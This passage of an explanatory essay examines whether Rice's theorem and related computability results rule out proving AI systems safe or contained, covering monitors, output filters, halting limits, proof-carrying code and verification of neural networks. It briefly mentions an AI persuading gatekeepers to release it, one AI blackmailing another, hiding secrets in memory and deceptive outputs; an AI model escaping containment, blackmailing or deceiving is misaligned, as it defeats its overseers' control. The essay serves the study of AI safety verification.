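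Their definition of containment also requires deciding whether a program is harmful before it runs. A monitor that runs alongside the program can instead let HaltHarm run and block HarmHumans() if it is called. That call happens only if T halts, and the monitor blocks it then, so nobody has to predict whether T halts. Real containment is harder because harmful actions aren't labelled. A monitor has to recognise them among ordinary messages, purchases and pieces of code, and this difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

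The argument became more cautious. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version makes this claim only about "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. The nonzero error rate applies only to methods that have to judge every program, so a correct proof about a single program leaves no error.

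To illustrate the difficulty, both versions cite about forty Turing machines, each with five states, that nobody had yet proved to run forever. The proof of the value of S(5) has since settled all of them.

### All programs or one system?

A month after the 2021 paper, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that developers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

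Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as subroutines, because the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. CSER accepts that complex systems may still have consequences that nobody foresees.

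Even for a single system, it may be impossible to decide in general which inputs lead to harm. HaltHarm is one program, but no algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether it will do harm. The same is true of an agent that runs any code its users send and acts on the results. Whether HaltHarm does harm on at least one input, however, is a single question, and the answer is easily seen to be yes. A safety proof for one system has to answer a single question of this kind, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that no such proof exists.

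Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, so CSER's suggestion about subroutines matters as much as its distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. Developers can still limit how long the agents' programs run and which files, accounts and networks they can reach.

The same dispute appears in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. The original poster asked about thought experiments in which one AI reads another's source code to learn how it makes decisions, for instance to blackmail it. The poster argued that if no algorithm can decide such properties, the blackmailer can't learn what it needs to know. One reply answered that the theorem doesn't prevent proofs about specific programs. Another, from a co-author of CSER's response, objected that the argument "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.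 A third dismissed Turing's proof as a trick that relies on a paradox. That objection fails because anyone with a halting checker could write the paradoxical program by adding a few lines of code.

The poster is right if the other AI's author knows the checker and designs the program to defeat it, as in Cohen's proof about viruses. A developer who benefits from being understood can instead write a program that the checker handles easily.

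Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some programs, but it doesn't show how common those programs are among the ones people write. It therefore doesn't imply that the only way to find out what most programs do is to run them, though people sometimes read it that way.

### Is safety a property of the function?

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem directly. In their wording, every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and their examples are "harm humans" and "display superintelligence". This leaves out the condition that the property must be semantic. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that several properties people want in an AI don't meet this condition, because they depend on how a machine computes:

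- **Intelligence.** Few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, even if its answers were the same as those of a fast one.
- **Containment.** A machine might write secret information on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output. Anyone who can read its memory learns the secret, but the function it computes is the same as that of a machine that never wrote the secret down.
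- **Morality.** A self-driving bus that works out the right manoeuvre after the crash hasn't acted well.

Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such properties are decidable, and that the question remains open until someone defines them precisely.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program runs, but other proofs show that some of these are undecidable too. For example, a system might count as "contained" if a certain secret never appears on its tape, even in intermediate work. If the secret is a single symbol, checking containment means deciding whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Requiring fast answers doesn't necessarily make a property decidable, because the time limit may grow with the input.

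Fox also cites role-playing experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as a reason to expect undecidability. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and, in three out of five attempts, persuaded a human gatekeeper over text chat to release it. These experiments are evidence about human gatekeepers, which is relevant to containment in practice but not to decidability.

Harm also depends on things outside the program. A network that recommends drug doses computes the same function whether its output goes to a doctor's screen or straight to an infusion pump, but a wrong dose is more dangerous if it goes to the pump. Safety becomes a semantic property only if someone defines it as a test on inputs and outputs. Rice's theorem and any proof of safety then apply to that test. If the test omits a danger, a system can provably pass it and still cause harm.

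### Requiring systems to halt

Melo and colleagues assume that a suitable test already exists, a *judge function* that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if all its outputs pass. They call choosing a judge that captures human values *outer alignment*, and a system's compliance with the judge *inner alignment*. Inner alignment is a semantic property, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable for arbitrary programs. To build an aligned system despite this, they recommend starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it.

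For example, suppose two networks always give outputs between 0 and 1. Their average also lies between 0 and 1, so averaging is a permitted operation, but adding is not, because the sum can reach 2. Starting from a few components, a designer can build infinitely many networks this way without verifying each one from scratch.

They also want every system to halt, but halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. Their output filter also works on systems that don't halt, as long as the judge always does. A system that runs forever without giving an output never gives a forbidden one, and the filter can check each action of a continuously running agent the way it checks an output. Halting is needed only if the system is required to give an answer.

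One of their proposals for ensuring that a system halts is to change its goal. Melo and colleagues suggested in 2024 penalising a system for running too long, and the 2025 version gives a formula:

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and the cost *C*(*t*) grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that maximises *U* therefore has a reason to stop. But a trained system may not pursue the goal its designers specified (the problem of inner alignment), so the formula doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The step counter they also suggest works regardless of the system's goals.

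The limit also has to be small enough for checking to be feasible. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that simulated 10¹⁸ steps per second would get through 2⁸⁰ in two weeks.

### Testing outputs and reading weights

According to Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), deciding whether a system meets a requirement on all its inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal notes that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision aren't Turing complete in the strict sense, so for them the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

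Agarwal also argues that no method for certifying alignment can have all three of these features:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** it runs in polynomial time.

Part of the argument is statistical. Consider a system that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. If a verifier tests no inputs in that range, it can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Any number of tests will leave gaps between the tested inputs.

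Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for systems that change over time. If a verifier checks finitely many outputs of each version and accepts whenever they are all correct, some series of versions will pass every check but misbehave on inputs the verifier didn't try.

These results describe the limits of testing, but a verifier can also inspect the system itself. In Agarwal's example, it only has to look up θ and compare it with 0.05. For a ReLU network, a single linear program covers the infinitely many inputs that share an on/off pattern. When the requirements are also linear, the trilemma depends entirely on the presumed difficulty of NP-complete problems. If P equalled NP, reachability for these networks would have a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the weights and is always right, so one method would be sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier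 would remain even if P equalled NP is therefore wrong for these networks.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that one version of a system is safe may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule must treat programs that compute the same function alike, and it must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Given one further condition about programs that never produce an output, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after the next change", which is semantic and non-trivial.

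Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs and the conclusion is about each one. Let the requirement be that a program gives an output on every input, and let each successor work as follows:

1. Ignore the input, and run the previous program on 0 and on 1.
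2. If the two outputs are equal, output that number plus 1. Otherwise, run forever.

A program that returns its input unchanged meets the requirement, but its successor runs forever, because 0 and 1 are different. This rule therefore satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. If the first program always outputs 0, however, its successor always outputs 1, the next always outputs 2, and so on. What the system computes changes at every step, but a short proof by induction shows that every version meets the requirement.

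Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AI can solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, while an equally powerful one needs its own supervisor, and so on. This argument holds only if a weaker supervisor is limited to observing part of the system's behaviour. But a supervisor can also check proofs, and a proof checker can be far simpler than the system that found the proof.

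*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour. Some questions about a universal system are undecidable when its inputs can vary without limit, but it may still be possible to prove that the system meets a particular requirement.

The table compares the main arguments on the three gaps.

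| Argument | Systems it covers | What counts as safe | Architecture it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs, with a further assumption to reach a superintelligence | No harm to people | Able to simulate a universal Turing machine |
| Melo and colleagues | All programs | Every output passes the judge function | Turing machines, with halting systems as an exception |
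| Fox | All programs | Properties that may depend on how the machine computes | Turing machines |
| Agarwal | All networks of a given type | A sufficient score that depends only on the function | Feed-forward or Turing complete, with a separate result for each |
| Gumbau Mezquita | All programs and their successors | A semantic property | Turing complete and able to modify itself |

None of these results shows that a particular system, with known weights and a precise requirement, lacks a proof of safety.

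### Computing with real numbers

Some impossibility results about neural networks have a different source. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that work on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. An algorithm can use as many digits as it needs, but only finitely many, so it has to work from approximations.

Suppose a classifier has to decide from a number's digits whether it is greater than 0. If the number is exactly 0, the classifier can never rule out a later non-zero digit, just as an algorithm can't settle borderline cases for tanh networks. A classifier's output has to jump at the boundary between two classes, but a computable function on the real numbers has to be continuous. Boche and colleagues use "Type 1 failure" for problems like this one that no algorithm can solve with guaranteed accuracy. They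 also prove that no algorithm can reliably predict when an approximate solution to such a problem will fail.

In a "Type 2 failure", a correct solution exists but no algorithm can find it from data. This provably happens in training, since no single learning algorithm can exactly recover every real-valued network from examples of its inputs and outputs.

Rice's theorem is about deciding properties of programs, which are finite texts, and its proof relies on programs that can run other programs. The results of Boche and colleagues are about computing or learning a function, which is difficult because an algorithm must answer after reading only finitely many digits of a real number. Quantisation removes this difficulty by making the possible values discrete, and learning also becomes possible in some cases if an approximate result is good enough. But Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm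 can determine in general which quantised values faithfully represent the original real-valued problem, so a guarantee for the quantised version may not carry over to the original.

### Building systems that a checker can handle

A developer can avoid the limits of a universal checker by choosing a form of program that is easy to check. Suppose the requirement is that every output passes some test that always halts. The developer can add an output filter to any program, and the checker then only has to recognise the filter in the code. If the original program already met the requirement, the filter doesn't change what it computes. So for every function that meets the requirement, the checker accepts at least one program that computes it. Rice's theorem prevents the checker from recognising every program that complies, but the developer needs only one of them.

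Some requirements have a higher price. As one of the forum replies points out, programming languages such as Coq and Idris can guarantee that the programs they accept halt. Suppose that an algorithm can list the accepted programs of such a language as *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and that all of them halt on every input. Define

*d*(*n*) = *pₙ*(*n*) + 1

This function is computable and always has a value, but it differs from *p*₀ on input 0, from *p*₁ on input 1, and so on, so no program on the list computes it. Every language of this kind therefore leaves out some functions that a halting program could compute, including an interpreter for the language itself.

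Another approach is *proof-carrying code*, in which the producer of a program attaches a proof that the program meets a requirement. The user's computer checks the proof line by line before running the program. Checking a given proof is decidable even when no algorithm can find proofs for all correct programs. A self-modifying system could attach a proof to each new version and keep running the old version until the checker accepts the new one.

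Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system has to wait for each check and can't take a safe action if the proof is missing or too long. By Gödel's theorem, some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. These limits make the system less capable, but they don't make the accepted programs any less safe.

A third approach uses a checker that never certifies an unsafe system but sometimes returns no verdict. Agarwal tested one such checker, bound propagation, on a ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The network's output was required to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checker certified boxes that covered up to 49% of this region and returned "inconclusive" for larger ones. For the whole region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002.

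A more exact method could answer the question here. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A verifier would need to solve only one linear program for each piece. For large networks, exact methods can require too much computation, and a checker that sometimes gives no answer may be the only practical option.

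Agarwal recommends that developers state which inputs a safety claim covers, what guarantee it gives for them, and what it leaves out. A proof for one box of inputs doesn't cover inputs outside it, and a good score on a set of test questions is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Networks that nobody wrote

All these approaches are easier to apply to ordinary software than to a trained network. A programmer usually has a reason for each line of code, and those reasons can become steps in a proof. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights to improve a network's outputs on examples. It doesn't favour weights that allow a short proof, and there may be nobody who knows why the network behaves as it does. This weakens CSER's comparison with everyday engineering. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly argue that machine learning makes it harder to assume anything about how a system will eventually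 behave.

The objection is important, but it isn't a consequence of Rice's theorem. Reachability is decidable for a feed-forward ReLU network, however its weights were produced. The problem is that finding the proof may take too much computation, or that nobody can state the requirement precisely.

Melo and colleagues propose choosing an architecture with guarantees before training begins. This works for properties that hold whatever the weights are, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps or keeping an output between 0 and 1. It doesn't ensure that a network recognises pedestrians, because that depends on the weights.

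Developers can also make training search for weights that are easy to verify. Agarwal's network learned from sampled points, so its training did not favour tight bounds. Agarwal cites work by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who included the bounds in the training objective to produce image classifiers that a verifier could prove robust.

If the network is too hard to analyse, a developer can put it inside a wrapper, a program that limits what the network can do. A wrapper that blocks every payment above £1,000 works regardless of how the network chooses payments, and a proof of this needs only the wrapper's code. Nobody has written such a test for the rule "never deceive the user". Developers can train another network to detect deceptive outputs, and Melo and colleagues compare their judge function to classifiers that companies already use to block harmful text. But they note that a learned filter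 has no provable guarantee, because it may fail on inputs unlike those in its training data.
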